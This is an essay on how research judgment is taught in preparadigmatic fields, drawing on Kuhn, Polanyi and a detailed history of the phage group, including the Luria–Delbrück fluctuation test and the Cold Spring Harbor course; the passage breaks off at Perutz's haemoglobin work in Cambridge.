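# Teaching research taste in fields without a settled paradigm: early molecular biology, cybernetics, early AI and alignment research

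## What is research taste, and what is a preparadigmatic field?

Research taste is the judgment a researcher uses to choose problems, experiments and explanations before results can settle the choice. A student uses it to pick a thesis topic, and a laboratory head uses it to drop a project when the early data look unpromising. Newcomers mostly learn it from older colleagues, which works well enough when those colleagues agree about what good research looks like, but in some fields they do not. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) supplied the usual terms for this difference. A mature science has a *paradigm*, meaning shared concepts, methods, standards and model solutions that guide its ordinary work. A field is *preparadigmatic* if no such framework has yet won general acceptance.

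Molecular biology in the 1940s, cybernetics (the postwar study of control and communication in animals and machines) and artificial intelligence in its first decades had to train people while their founders were still arguing about basics. Alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, may now be in a similar position. If so, the older fields offer evidence about how to teach judgment under those conditions and how that teaching can go wrong.

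### Narrow and broad senses of taste

People disagree about how much "research taste" covers. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, defined it narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as roughly the ability to choose good problems to work on. AI researchers also commonly use it more broadly, to cover every open-ended decision in a project, such as which anomaly deserves a week of attention, whether an experiment would separate two explanations, and when to give up. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) come close to the broad usage in *TasteVal*, a test of AI systems' research judgment, where they count picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. The *Research Taste* entry on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, describes an intuition that guides people towards productive lines of inquiry. That definition is probably incomplete,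 since researchers also reason their way to such choices.

The broad sense is more useful for a question about teaching because it includes decisions that get feedback at very different speeds. A student can find out within a day that an experiment was badly designed, but may take a year or more to find out that a problem was badly chosen, and so gets far more practice at designing experiments than at choosing problems.

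Jaffe and Sherburn measured only the fast part of taste. They fixed eight problems in AI development, let a model propose experiments one after another, and had a separate coding agent run them on a single processor for up to 40 hours. They compared the results with the best attempt on each task by human experts working under the same limits. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as those experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). So machines can already do this part of taste very well. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and deliberately built tasks with quick feedback and easily checked scores.

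Choosing the problem is harder to score. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy, argued in *Problem Solving* (1957) that recognising a problem that is both soluble and worth solving is already a discovery. The investigator must guess at something hidden, weigh his own ability against a difficulty he has not yet met, and judge whether the answer would justify the talent and money it would require. If the task turns out to be insoluble, he wastes his collaborators' effort along with his own, but playing safe may waste just as much. Polanyi nevertheless thought experience showed that people can make such estimates with considerable reliability.

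### Fields before and after a paradigm

Researchers who share a paradigm get part of that estimate from it. One of Kuhn's examples of a field without a paradigm is the study of light before Newton, which was divided among rival schools. One held that light consisted of particles leaving material bodies, another that it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third that it involved something the eye gave off. Each school favoured the phenomena its theory explained best. Every writer felt forced to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and responded to the other schools as much as to nature. Kuhn considered these people scientists who made real contributions, but he judged the sum of their work to be "something less than science."

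Without a paradigm, all the facts that might bear on a subject look about equally relevant. Seventeenth-century compilers of natural histories recorded the heat produced by mixing substances, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which long remained too complicated for theory. They also omitted facts that turned out to be important. Almost no early accounts of electricity mention that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again. The bounce seemed to be a mechanical effect, so observers dismissed it. This was a failure of taste, but hardly a personal one, because no one yet had grounds for a better judgment.

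Electricity also shows how a field gets out of this condition. In the first half of the eighteenth century there were nearly as many theories of electricity as important experimenters. One group thought of it as a fluid, so they focused on conduction. Their theory explained poorly much of what was already known about attraction and repulsion, but it led several of them to try bottling the fluid, and at least two investigators independently arrived at the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to win the field over to his theory. The theory still could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but it gave electricians a shared idea of which experiments were worth doing, and they could stop arguing about fundamentals and build specialised equipment.

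Kuhn called work done under a paradigm *normal science* and compared it to solving puzzles. A puzzle in his sense need not be important, but it must have a solution. A jigsaw with pieces drawn at random from two different boxes may have no solution, so it can't test anyone's skill. A community with a paradigm chooses problems that it can assume are soluble as long as the paradigm holds, and a student in such a field inherits a good deal of research taste from this criterion. But the same criterion can cut the community off from socially important problems that don't fit the puzzle form. Kuhn suggested that two pressing problems, curing cancer and securing a lasting peace, may not be puzzles at all.

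Normal science enters a *crisis* when researchers repeatedly fail to explain an important anomaly and propose more and more divergent repairs, until few of them agree on what the paradigm is. A few months before Werner Heisenberg's 1925 paper opened the way to a new quantum theory, Wolfgang Pauli told a friend that physics was terribly confused and that he wished he had been a movie comedian. Research in a crisis looks much like research in a preparadigmatic field, except that the disagreement is smaller and better defined. Physicists in 1925 still had a large stock of solved problems to teach from.

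Kuhn added that the people who invent new paradigms are almost always very young or new to the field, because they are the least committed to its existing rules. He admitted that this generalisation badly needed systematic study. If it is even partly true, training that passes on established judgment too thoroughly may make students less likely to invent a new paradigm.

### Learning from examples

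Kuhn thought students learn a theory by working through its problems, rather than by learning the theory and its rules first and then practicing. Newton's second law, f = ma, is better described as a sketch of a law, because its working form changes from case to case. For a falling body it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), where s is distance and t is time. For a simple pendulum of length l at an angle θ it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²), and for a gyroscope the equation is even harder to recognize as a version of f = ma. Students often report that they read a chapter, understood it perfectly, and then could not do the problems at the end. They usually get past this by learning to see the new problem as similar to one they have already solved.

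Researchers also solve new problems by treating them like ones already solved. Galileo learned to see a ball rolling down one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's ideal pendulums, and Daniel Bernoulli found a way to treat water flowing from an opening like Huygens's pendulum. All three used one principle, roughly that a body can rise as far as it has fallen, but someone who knew only its wording could have done very little with it.

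In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn called such solved problems *exemplars*. Scientists can agree that Newton solved a problem permanently and still disagree, without noticing, about what made the solution good. They don't need a full set of rules as long as they trust the same exemplars, but when they lose that trust, they start to debate the rules. In preparadigmatic periods, scientists argue frequently about which methods, problems and standards are legitimate, and Kuhn thought these arguments did more to define schools than to produce agreement. A newcomer to such a field would therefore probably find plenty of advice about method but few examples that everyone accepts.

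The postscript also corrected Kuhn's original account, which had treated early fields as if they had no paradigms. Critics had pressed him on what the word meant, and one sympathetic reader, Margaret Masterman, counted at least twenty-two uses of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes the exchange over the book in which she, Karl Popper and Stephen Toulmin took part. Kuhn now held that the schools of a preparadigmatic period have their own paradigms. As a field matures, it gains a different kind of paradigm, which identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and guarantees that a clever enough practitioner will succeed. On this view, a newcomer to a preparadigmatic field has exemplars to study, but each school offers a different set.

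Researchers in a mature field still differ in taste. Albert Einstein found an inconsistency in the old quantum theory intolerable, while Niels Bohr expected it to work itself out. Kuhn suggested that such differences help a community spread its risks. In his view, science would stop if everyone chased every anomaly, and there would be few or no revolutions if nobody chased any.

Kuhn described what students absorb from exemplars as *tacit knowledge*, a phrase he took from Polanyi. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began with physical skills. A cyclist can keep his balance without being able to say how, and may even have an entirely wrong theory of it. A medical student can memorise the symptoms of a disease, but the knowledge is useless until he has learned to apply it at the bedside. A taxonomist needs many years of practice to become expert at classifying new insects. Polanyi allowed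 that studies of a skill's separate movements may be useful in training, but any instruction leaves a gap that the pupil has to close for himself. In a passage from *Personal Knowledge*, reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, he wrote that an apprentice picks up even rules the master does not know he follows, and can do so only by imitating him, to that extent, uncritically. If that is right, a newcomer has to trust a master's judgment in order to absorb it, and cannot check it first.

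### Why taste is slow to learn

Someone who distrusts masters could try to learn from results alone, but *Research Taste Exercises* points out that it often takes months to find out whether an idea was good, so a researcher gets only a few results a year. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, a 2025 paper, adds that many promising-looking AI ideas fail in practice after using significant labour and computation. Learners therefore rely on *proxy feedback*, a quick and easy judgment of an idea that stands in for carrying it out. The obvious way to get it is to ask a mentor to rate a list of ideas. Each rating is less reliable than the result of a finished project, but the learner hopes to make up for this by collecting many ratings.

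An example with invented numbers shows what the trade is worth. Suppose that good and bad ideas are equally common, and that a finished project reveals without error which kind its idea was. Each project then answers one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, which is the amount of information called a *bit*. Three projects give 3 bits. Now suppose that a learner collects a verdict of "good" or "bad" on each of 100 other ideas, and that the verdicts are right 60% of the time for good and bad ideas alike. If p is the chance that a verdict is right, the information in it is

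1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.6 this is about 0.029 bits per rating, so the 100 ratings give about 2.9 bits, nearly as much as the three projects. An afternoon with a few mentors would therefore provide roughly as much information as a year of research.

The result depends heavily on how accurate the mentors are. At 70% accuracy, the same 100 ratings give about 12 bits of information, and at 55% they give about 0.7. When mentors are only slightly better than chance, doubling their edge roughly quadruples the information.

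It also depends on the errors being independent, so that a mistake about one idea gives no hint of a mistake about the next. A bias that all the mentors share, such as undervaluing ideas that need a lot of mathematics, breaks this condition. A learner who knew about the bias could correct for it and might gain even more than 2.9 bits, but one who doesn't know will acquire it along with everything else, and won't discover it by asking more mentors. Suppose 101 mentors rate the same idea, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right about 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time if they always agree because they all learned to think alike. Only finished projects would expose the problem, and the learner had too few of those.

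Shared bias is a realistic worry. *Research Taste Exercises* warns that advisors and collaborators strongly influence a person's taste. It quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who recalled that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah saw much truth in this but cautioned against survivorship bias, because people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

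Proxies based on a whole community's judgments have the same weakness. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes a general lack of clear signals for learning or evaluating taste. Researchers have mostly used measures of what other researchers liked instead. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and uses citations to train a model in it. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature through 2025, then compared them with 2026 papers from the same fields. On ideas, the proposals matched those papers only about 18% as well as the papers matched one another.

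That measures agreement, and a proposal that matches no human paper might be a good idea the field has missed. To address this, Zhong and colleagues had expert reviewers judge proposals without knowing where they came from. The reviewers rated the ones with no human counterpart lowest. This is some evidence that the field's choices were sound, though reviewers who learned their judgment from the same literature would tend to share any of its blind spots.

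In a mature science the danger is limited, because mentors and reviewers take their standards from exemplars that have survived long use. A preparadigmatic field has no such exemplars. Its schools hold up different work as exemplary, and a newcomer has to trust one of them before he can judge it. Nobody can be sure whose judgment to copy, and reputation is a poor guide. In the middle of the eighteenth century, Jean-Antoine Nollet was the most influential electrical researcher on the Continent, and a student could reasonably have gone to learn from him. Franklin later reported that Nollet lived to see himself the last of his sect, except for one pupil.

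## How did the phage group train newcomers to molecular biology?

Max Delbrück was himself a newcomer to biology when he reached the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1937. He was a theoretical physicist from Berlin with a fellowship to study fruit-fly genetics in Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory. He made little progress. He told Carolyn Harding (1979), in *Max Delbrück*, an interview for Caltech's archives, that the papers were forbidding and every genotype was "about a mile long." Then he missed a seminar on *bacteriophage* (*phage*), a virus that infects bacteria, and asked the speaker what it had been about.

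The speaker, Emory Ellis, was a physical chemist who had taught himself microbiology. Using a few dozen dishes and pipettes, he had isolated a phage from a litre of Los Angeles sewage. When he added the phage to a plate covered with bacteria, each virus particle left a clear hole about a millimetre wide by the next morning. By counting these holes, or *plaques*, he could count particles too small to see. Delbrück had never hoped for such simple experiments on "something like atoms in biology." He asked two colleagues whether he should switch to phage, and with their encouragement he stopped working on flies.

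### A simple question in a confused field

Delbrück chose to study how a virus particle multiplies. One particle infects a bacterium, and about half an hour later the cell bursts and releases about 200 more. *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (National Academy of Sciences, 1993), a chapter of William Hayes's memoir of Delbrück, describes understanding this process and the nature of the gene as the basic aims of what became the phage group. The two aims belonged together because a virus that copies itself inside a cell does much the same thing as a gene.

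The geneticist H. J. Muller had suggested phage as the simplest model for the gene in 1922, before Delbrück did, according to the complete memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024). But Ellis's plaques let researchers study the question by counting, and the results came quickly. A fly geneticist waited about ten days for each new generation, while a phage worker could set up an experiment one day and read the result the next, so newcomers would get a lot of practice designing experiments.

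Delbrück then needed colleagues. At the end of 1940 he met Salvador Luria, an Italian doctor and refugee who was working on phage in New York. In 1943 he invited Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist from St. Louis, to visit him at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, where he taught physics. He joked that the three were two enemy aliens and another misfit. Hayes quotes the electron microscopist Thomas Anderson in the National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993). Anderson remembered Delbrück's early papers as a "little green island of logic" in a mud-flat of conflicting reports and pointless polemics, a state similar to the one Kuhn described in electrical research before it had a paradigm.

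### The fluctuation test

Luria and Delbrück's experiment in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943) best shows what the group considered good work. It began with the familiar observation that a cloudy culture of bacteria clears within hours when phage attacks and kills the cells, but often turns cloudy again some hours or days later. The cloudiness returns because a few resistant bacteria have survived and multiplied, and Luria and Delbrück asked where the resistance came from. Under the *mutation* hypothesis, a few bacteria had become resistant by chance before they were exposed to the virus. Under the *acquired immunity* hypothesis, every bacterium had the same small chance of surviving an attack, and survival made it and its descendants immune.

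Biologists disagreed widely on such questions. Robert Robbins contrasts two of them in his introduction to a 2001 reprint of Luria and Delbrück. Theodosius Dobzhansky thought in 1941 that bacteria might be the best material for exact studies of mutation, while Julian Huxley wrote in 1943 that bacteria had no genes in the usual sense.

The two hypotheses couldn't be tested directly, because the only way to find a resistant bacterium was to add the virus, and afterwards both predicted the same thing, a survivor with resistant descendants. Luria tried to measure whether the proportion of resistant bacteria rose as a culture grew, as it should if mutants kept accumulating, but his numbers varied wildly from day to day. After several months, he worked out why while watching a colleague play a slot machine, losing most of the time and then hitting the jackpot. Genes to Genomes, the Genetics Society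 of America's blog, reproduces Luria's account of how this set him thinking about bacteria. A mutation early in a culture's growth would be like a jackpot, because the mutant would have time to leave a huge number of descendants. The mutation hypothesis therefore predicted the wide variation he had seen.

Robbins explains the idea with a toy example. Suppose a culture has grown to 64 bacteria, 12 of them resistant, and someone divides it into eight groups of eight. If the 12 fall into the groups at random, the counts might be 3, 2, 3, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a *variance* (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1.25. If the 12 instead belong to two families, one of eight and one of four, and relatives stay together, the counts are 8, 4 and six zeros. The mean is still 1.5, but the variance is 7.75.

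Under the acquired immunity hypothesis, each of a great many bacteria has the same tiny, independent chance of surviving, so the number of survivors follows a *Poisson distribution*, whose variance equals its mean. Under the mutation hypothesis, the survivors come in families, and the variance depends on how big the families are.

To calculate it, measure time in units that make a culture grow as N₀eᵗ, and let a be each bacterium's chance of mutating per unit of time. A mutant that arose a time s before the test has by then left a family of eˢ bacteria. The culture was smaller at that time, so if N is its final size, the expected number of mutations in a short interval ds was only aNe⁻ˢ ds. Multiplying the two gives aN ds, in which s has cancelled out. The rare early mutations therefore add as many resistant bacteria, on average, as the common late ones. But they add far more to the variance,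 which depends on the square of family size: aNe⁻ˢ × e²ˢ = aNeˢ. Summing over the whole period of growth gives

mean = aNt, variance = aN(eᵗ − 1),

so the variance is (eᵗ − 1)/t times the mean. After only ten doublings, this ratio is already about 150, while acquired immunity predicts a ratio of 1. The calculation assumes that resistant bacteria grow as fast as sensitive ones, and Luria and Delbrück checked that they did.

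Luria first made sure that his counting was reliable. Ten samples from a single culture contained between 13 and 26 resistant bacteria, roughly the spread that chance would produce. Then he grew many separate cultures, each from a few hundred bacteria at most, and exposed them to the virus. One experiment tested 87 complete cultures:

| Resistant bacteria in the culture | Number of cultures |
|---|---|
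| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 2–5 | 12 |
| 6–20 | 11 |
| 21–100 | 12 |
| 101–500 | 6 |

The cultures had a mean of 28.6 resistant cells and a variance of 6,431, about 225 times the mean. If the bacteria had acquired their immunity, nearly every culture should have contained between 13 and 45 resistant cells. A third of the cultures contained none, though even one such culture would have been practically impossible if immunity were acquired.

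The empty cultures also revealed how often mutations happened. The number of mutations in each culture, unlike the number of mutants, should follow a Poisson distribution. The proportion of cultures with no mutation, p₀, is then e⁻ᵐ, where m is the average number of mutations per culture. Therefore

m = −ln(p₀) = −ln(29/87) ≈ 1.10.

Each culture contained about 2.4 × 10⁸ bacteria, which gives a rate of 0.32 × 10⁻⁸ mutations per bacterium per division, or about one in 300 million.

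The mutation theory did not fit the data perfectly. An estimate of the mutation rate based on the mean count was about five times as high as one based on the number of empty cultures, and in all but one experiment the counts varied more than predicted. Luria and Delbrück reported both discrepancies and attributed them to more early mutations than expected. Early mutations produce large families, which raise the mean but don't affect the number of empty cultures. Neither discrepancy supported acquired immunity, which predicted far less variation than the mutation theory did.

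For a student, the paper was a worked example of how to turn a stale dispute into a good problem, so it could serve as one of Kuhn's exemplars. The dispute was about what happens inside individual bacteria, which nobody could observe directly. Luria and Delbrück found a quantity for which the two sides' predictions differed by a factor of hundreds, and which could be measured with ordinary dishes and pipettes. They also noticed that the scatter that had ruined Luria's earlier measurements was the evidence they needed. They thought the same apparent lack of reproducibility had held back the quantitative study of bacterial variation in general, and they hoped others would now pursue that work.

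It is less clear how much of the judgment behind the experiment a reader could absorb. Luria and Delbrück described the failed measurements in a few sentences, and Luria didn't publish the story of the slot machine until 1984. Someone working at the next bench would have seen how long Luria was stuck and what else he tried, while a reader saw mostly the argument he and Delbrück constructed once they knew the answer.

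### Seven phages and one host

Others could imitate such experiments only with comparable material. Until 1944 most phage workers used viruses and bacteria that they had isolated themselves. When two laboratories got different results, they could not tell whether one was wrong or they had studied different organisms. Delbrück negotiated what the group called the "phage treaty," an agreement to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect strain B of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

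The treaty settled which phages newcomers would study, because a student who has never worked with phage can't know which one will give clean results. Students could start with an organism that experienced people already understood, and could compare a surprising result with those people's results the same week. The drawback was that the group would be slow to learn about anything those seven phages did not do.

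### The course at Cold Spring Harbor

Luria and Delbrück had been spending their summers at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, since 1941. Delbrück gave the first phage course there in 1945 and was its main instructor for three years. He told Harding that Luria had probably pushed for the course, because Luria thought phage would become important only if more people worked on it. The laboratory's director, Milislav Demerec, hosted the course. He had switched from fruit-fly genetics to bacteria and phage, and he helped others do the same.

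Applicants had to pass a mathematics test, which also made it clear to biologists that this biology would be quantitative. Delbrück had tried teaching a similar course to undergraduates at Vanderbilt and found it hopeless, because they could not divide 5 × 10⁷ by 3 × 10⁴. The new course required students to be comfortable with large numbers, elements of calculus and "properties of exponential functions," which is most of what a student needs to follow the fluctuation test.

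Otherwise the course was open to almost anyone. Delbrück designed it for biochemists and physicists as well as biologists, and its students ranged from new postdocs to the eminent physicist Leo Szilard, who took it in 1947. In the National Academy of Sciences' *Return to Caltech* (1993), Hayes notes that up to 1953 about as many recruits to phage came from the physical sciences as from the biological sciences. Few of them had the same training, so the course had to give them a common background.

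Most of the course took place at the bench. In *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, Maloy (2024) credits the phage course and its successors with spreading new experimental methods to laboratories around the world, first through hands-on practice and later through published manuals. Technique was probably easier to teach than the choice of problems, because participants who handled the phage badly would know by the next morning, but a summer course could not show them whether they had chosen a good problem for the next five years.

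The instructors taught some of what the exercises could not. Gordon Lark was by far the youngest member of his class. In his memoir (Lark, 2015), he recalls that Szilard decided he had an education but no focus, and sent him to learn about phage. Lark could not afford the fees, so Mark Adams, who by then ran the course, hired him as a technician for the summer but told him to take the course before starting work. Adams paired him at the bench with Joe Bertani, which Lark considered an act of great insight and kindness. Lark also called Adams the best teacher he ever had and remembered Adams's love of elegance in science. Besides learning technique, Lark spent the summer with someone who could show him which experiments were worth admiring.

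The group kept in touch through meetings. Delbrück organised the first in 1947, and eight people came. The first three were in Nashville. From 1950 through 1981 the group met every year at Cold Spring Harbor, eventually with hundreds of participants. At the early meetings, a beginner could hear all the leading researchers in the field argue about unfinished work. Delbrück told the journalist Horace Freeland Judson, in a remark reproduced on *Phage Takes*, that the first principle was openness. Members were to tell each other what they were doing and thinking, and not care who had priority. He had copied this from the circle around the physicist Niels Bohr in Copenhagen.

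### "I don't believe a word of it"

The group's openness exposed people to Delbrück's opinion of their work, which was seldom flattering. When many of the group came to Pasadena in 1949, he dominated seminars several times a week and insisted that results fit into some kind of "pretty hypothesis." A typical response to a new finding was "I don't believe a word of it." According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, Ellis remembered hearing a milder "I don't believe it" when he showed Delbrück his growth curves in their first conversation, though Delbrück remembered being overwhelmed.

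Delbrück gave the same verdict on almost every idea, so students could learn almost nothing from it about which ideas were good, however well he could tell the difference. They must have benefited instead from the reasons he gave and from what they did about them. A student who expected to face Delbrück had a strong motive to look for missing controls beforehand. After enough of these sessions, the student might start to think of the objections without him.

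Delbrück's disbelief was also often mistaken. Why Evolution Is True's *Happy birthday Max Delbrück* (2016) says he refused to believe in the fruit fly mutants with altered body clocks found by Seymour Benzer, a former phage worker. Delbrück gave Harding another example. The physicist George Gamow had guessed early that DNA might specify proteins through a simple direct code. Everyone, including Delbrück, rejected the idea because Gamow got the chemistry wrong, but the real code turned out to follow rules nearly as simple. Delbrück said he had not been prepared to believe it.

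A student who deferred to him would have lost some good ideas. But according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir, he was always the first to admit that he had been wrong, which probably made students less likely to defer. Polanyi's apprentice has to trust a master uncritically, at least for a while. In the phage group, the master's most visible habit was distrust, so students who learned by copying him would eventually distrust his ideas too.

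Some of Delbrück's judgment did not fit any rule. After the war, researchers discovered that daylight helps bacteria and phage recover from ultraviolet damage. Many careful people, including Delbrück and Luria, had missed this because they always kept their plates in the same light. The two discoverers, who were a little less tidy, sometimes left plates or a water bath near the window, noticed that the results differed grossly, and worked out why. Delbrück called this the "principle of limited sloppiness." Albert Kelner, one of the two, was furious at the suggestion that he had been sloppy.

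Harding asked Delbrück whether he encouraged limited sloppiness in his students. Delbrück said that most of them were already too sloppy, so he had to encourage them to limit it, while Luria was so careful that he had missed several discoveries. He added that the principle was not really useful because nobody could say what "limited" meant. The same advice would have helped one person and harmed another, so the adviser had to know each person's work.

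### What became of the students

The phage course ran for 26 successive years and taught well over 400 people. About 130 people attended the first ten courses, and at least 30 of them became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. Delbrück's own impression was more modest. He told Harding that only a few participants took up phage, but that the course had at least produced a number of people who could read the phage literature with understanding. These readers were useful to a field with only a handful of members, because new results needed competent critics and Delbrück could not scrutinise them all himself.

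The figure of 30 cannot show how much difference the course made, because its students had selected themselves. They gave up part of a summer to study an obscure virus, and they had passed a test that excluded people who would have struggled. Many already cared about the problem. Erwin Schrödinger's short book *What Is Life?* had made Delbrück's early ideas about the gene famous among physicists and biologists. James Watson, who later helped discover the structure of DNA, admitted that he came mainly because of the legendary figure of Delbrück in that book. He would probably have taken up phage research without a course. The course is more likely to have changed Lark, but Szilard had already picked him out. Hayes concluded only that the course must at least have confirmed the students' interest.

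A fair test would compare people who took the course with similar people who applied but could not attend. Even that would measure recruitment rather than research taste, because a person can become a recognised phage worker and still choose dull problems, especially if the people who recognise them took the same course.

In *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), the sociologist Nicholas Mullins treated the phage group as a network of people and asked how such a network becomes an established field. This work led him to a general model with four stages, in which a loose grouping becomes a communicating network, then a tight cluster, and finally a specialty. According to the summary of the later version in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, most groups fail, success depends on whether a coherent group has a research programme, and a successful cluster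 eventually disperses. On this model, the course and the meetings turned a network into a cluster, but they could do so only because Delbrück already had a programme to recruit people into. The model is limited as evidence about teaching, because Mullins began with a group already known to have succeeded, and ties between people don't show whether they were choosing problems well.

Individual careers come closer to showing that the group passed on judgment. Around 1950 a wealthy man who suffered from shingles offered Caltech $100,000 to work on animal viruses. Delbrück and his colleagues knew nothing about the subject, so they invited the specialists to a meeting, but found their work uninspired. Delbrück then suggested sending Renato Dulbecco, one of his postdocs, on a three-month tour of the existing laboratories. Dulbecco recognised a problem that he already knew how to solve, and came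 back with the idea of making animal viruses form countable plaques, as phages do. Everyone else told him it could not work, but he tried it anyway, and it became the basis of quantitative research on animal viruses.

Chisholm (2014), in *Deep Reads*, describes phage workers who took the approach to more complex animals in the 1960s, including Benzer, who moved to fruit flies, Sydney Brenner, who chose a nematode worm, and George Streisinger, who chose the zebrafish. Each picked an organism that many people could share, searched systematically for mutants, and started a field. These are the group's best-known alumni, though, and historians don't write about the students who copied the style without success.

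### What the group left out

Most of what people know about the phage group comes from its admirers. In *William C. Summers, The American Phage Group*, Arun (2024) reviews a 2023 history by Summers, a molecular biologist and historian. Arun describes the earlier standard work, *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology* (1966), as a collection of essays celebrating Delbrück. Two members of the group, Gunther Stent and Watson, helped edit it. Arun also counts among the tributes an earlier account by Hayes, who reported the figures for the course. The student numbers are probably about right, but stories about how much people learned from Delbrück deserve more caution. Other writers have called his following a church, and Hayes compared Cold Spring Harbor to Mecca and Delbrück's laboratory to the Vatican.

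Summers gives more room to the group's lesser-known members, to the near absence of women and to phage research in other countries. He also discusses *lysogeny*, in which a phage lies dormant inside its host instead of killing it straight away, and the bacterium passes the phage on to its descendants until something triggers it to multiply. Arun reports that Summers found the group excluded lysogeny simply because it interfered with their agenda for molecular biology.

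Luria and Delbrück had certainly heard of lysogeny, in which a virus lies dormant inside a bacterium. In 1943 they checked their resistant bacteria for hidden virus, found none, and described them as non-lysogenic. But all seven phages in the treaty destroy the cells they infect, so a student who worked only with those would never have encountered a dormant one. This choice was defensible at first, because dormant viruses would have complicated every experiment on how phages multiply, and a group of a few dozen people can't study everything. But the treaty, the course and the meetings all reflected the same choice, so newcomers learned to see it as part of good phage work. André Lwoff, who had met the group in 1946 but never took the course, began to study lysogeny in Paris about three years later, and it proved to be one of the best problems in the field.

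Delbrück's neglect of biochemistry is harder to assess. He thought biochemists could go on tracing how cells turn one small molecule into another forever without learning how a gene copies itself. He still thought so in 1978, although he conceded to Harding that he might have been glib and arrogant about it. He also conceded that he had never learned any chemistry and had not wanted to take the time. His judgment about where to look was reasonable in 1940, because chemists were then mostly studying questions other than how genes copy themselves.

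But one of them, Oswald Avery, was studying the right substance. In 1943 he and his colleagues found that DNA could transfer an inherited trait from one strain of bacteria to another. Luria and Delbrück had both visited him while the work was in progress. Avery described the discovery in a long letter to his brother, who worked at Vanderbilt, and Delbrück read it in the brother's office at about the time it arrived. Biologists then argued for years over whether traces of protein in the samples were responsible. By Delbrück's account, the biochemist Rollin Hotchkiss did most of the work of ruling that out. In 1952, nine years after the letter, Hershey and Martha Chase used phage to show that DNA was the virus's hereditary material.

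Some newcomers still paid attention to chemistry. Lark remembers that Adams moved between the phage course and a rival group of enzyme chemists, and that Avery's work had already convinced him about DNA. But such people were rare, and *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape* describes Delbrück's followers and the chemists around Arthur Kornberg as two groups that hardly exchanged information. If that is right, the phage group gave up some breadth for the close agreement that made it easy to join.

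Charity funding also helped. Phages are viruses, and Creager (2010), in *The paradox of the phage group*, points out that charities were funding virus research generously before the US government funded much basic biology. Ellis had a cancer fellowship, and Delbrück joined a project meant to clarify the role of viruses in cancer. After a year, Ellis had to return to mouse tumours under his funder's conditions. When Delbrück returned to Caltech as a professor, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the polio charity behind the March of Dimes, supported his phage work. Watson's fellowship ended early, in 1952, because he had decided to leave Copenhagen for Cambridge. Delbrück backed him strongly, and the polio foundation gave him a new fellowship.

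A physicist who wanted to understand the gene could therefore make a living from money that people donated because they feared polio. This makes it harder to attribute the group's success to good taste. Delbrück chose phage because it was simple, and he would probably have chosen it without the charities, but his students might not have found jobs. Researchers with an equally good question about a harmless fungus would have had a weaker case for that money.

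In the early 1950s Delbrück became interested in how living things sense the world, and chose to study *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose stalks bend towards light. He gathered a group around it, and from 1965 he organised eight workshops at Cold Spring Harbor, each lasting about two months. He led or took part in every one, and more than 100 people attended in all. Chisholm judges that he spent the last quarter century of his career on the fungus "to little avail." The comparison with phage isn't exact, since Delbrück was older and the senses may be a harder subject than how a virus multiplies. But the leader, the place and much of the teaching were the same, so those things alone probably don't explain the phage group's success.

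## How did molecular biologists in Cambridge and Paris learn to choose problems?

A small research unit in Cambridge, England, and a group in the attic of the Pasteur Institute in Paris did about as much for molecular biology as the phage group. Neither ran anything like the Cold Spring Harbor course, and newcomers learned mainly by joining people who were already arguing about what to do next.

### Long projects and a free hand

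Max Perutz, a chemist from Vienna, came to Cambridge in 1936 and soon chose to work on the structure of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. The problem occupied him for more than twenty years. He gave his reasons for choosing it in *The Medical Research Council, Laboratory of Molecular Biology* (Perutz, 1996). Enzymes drive the chemical reactions in living cells, all known enzymes were proteins, and biologists believed that genes were proteins too, but hardly anyone knew how proteins were built. X-ray crystallography, which works out the positions of atoms from the way a crystal scatters X-rays, was the only method that could in principle reveal this. Haemoglobin was easy to obtain and formed crystals. Its structure was an excellent problem even though the belief about genes was wrong and the method could not yet solve any protein.

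It was also a very slow one. When the Nazi annexation of Austria cut off Perutz's money, the physicist Lawrence Bragg got him a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. In 1947 the Medical Research Council (MRC), which funds medical research for the British government, set up a unit for Perutz and his colleague John Kendrew. Kendrew produced the first rough structure of a protein ten years later. Until then, a student who joined the unit could not have told from its results whether Perutz had good taste or was just stubborn. Perutz gave much of the credit to Harold Himsworth, the MRC's secretary, who supported the work through many lean years though he had only the faintest hope that it would ever benefit medicine.

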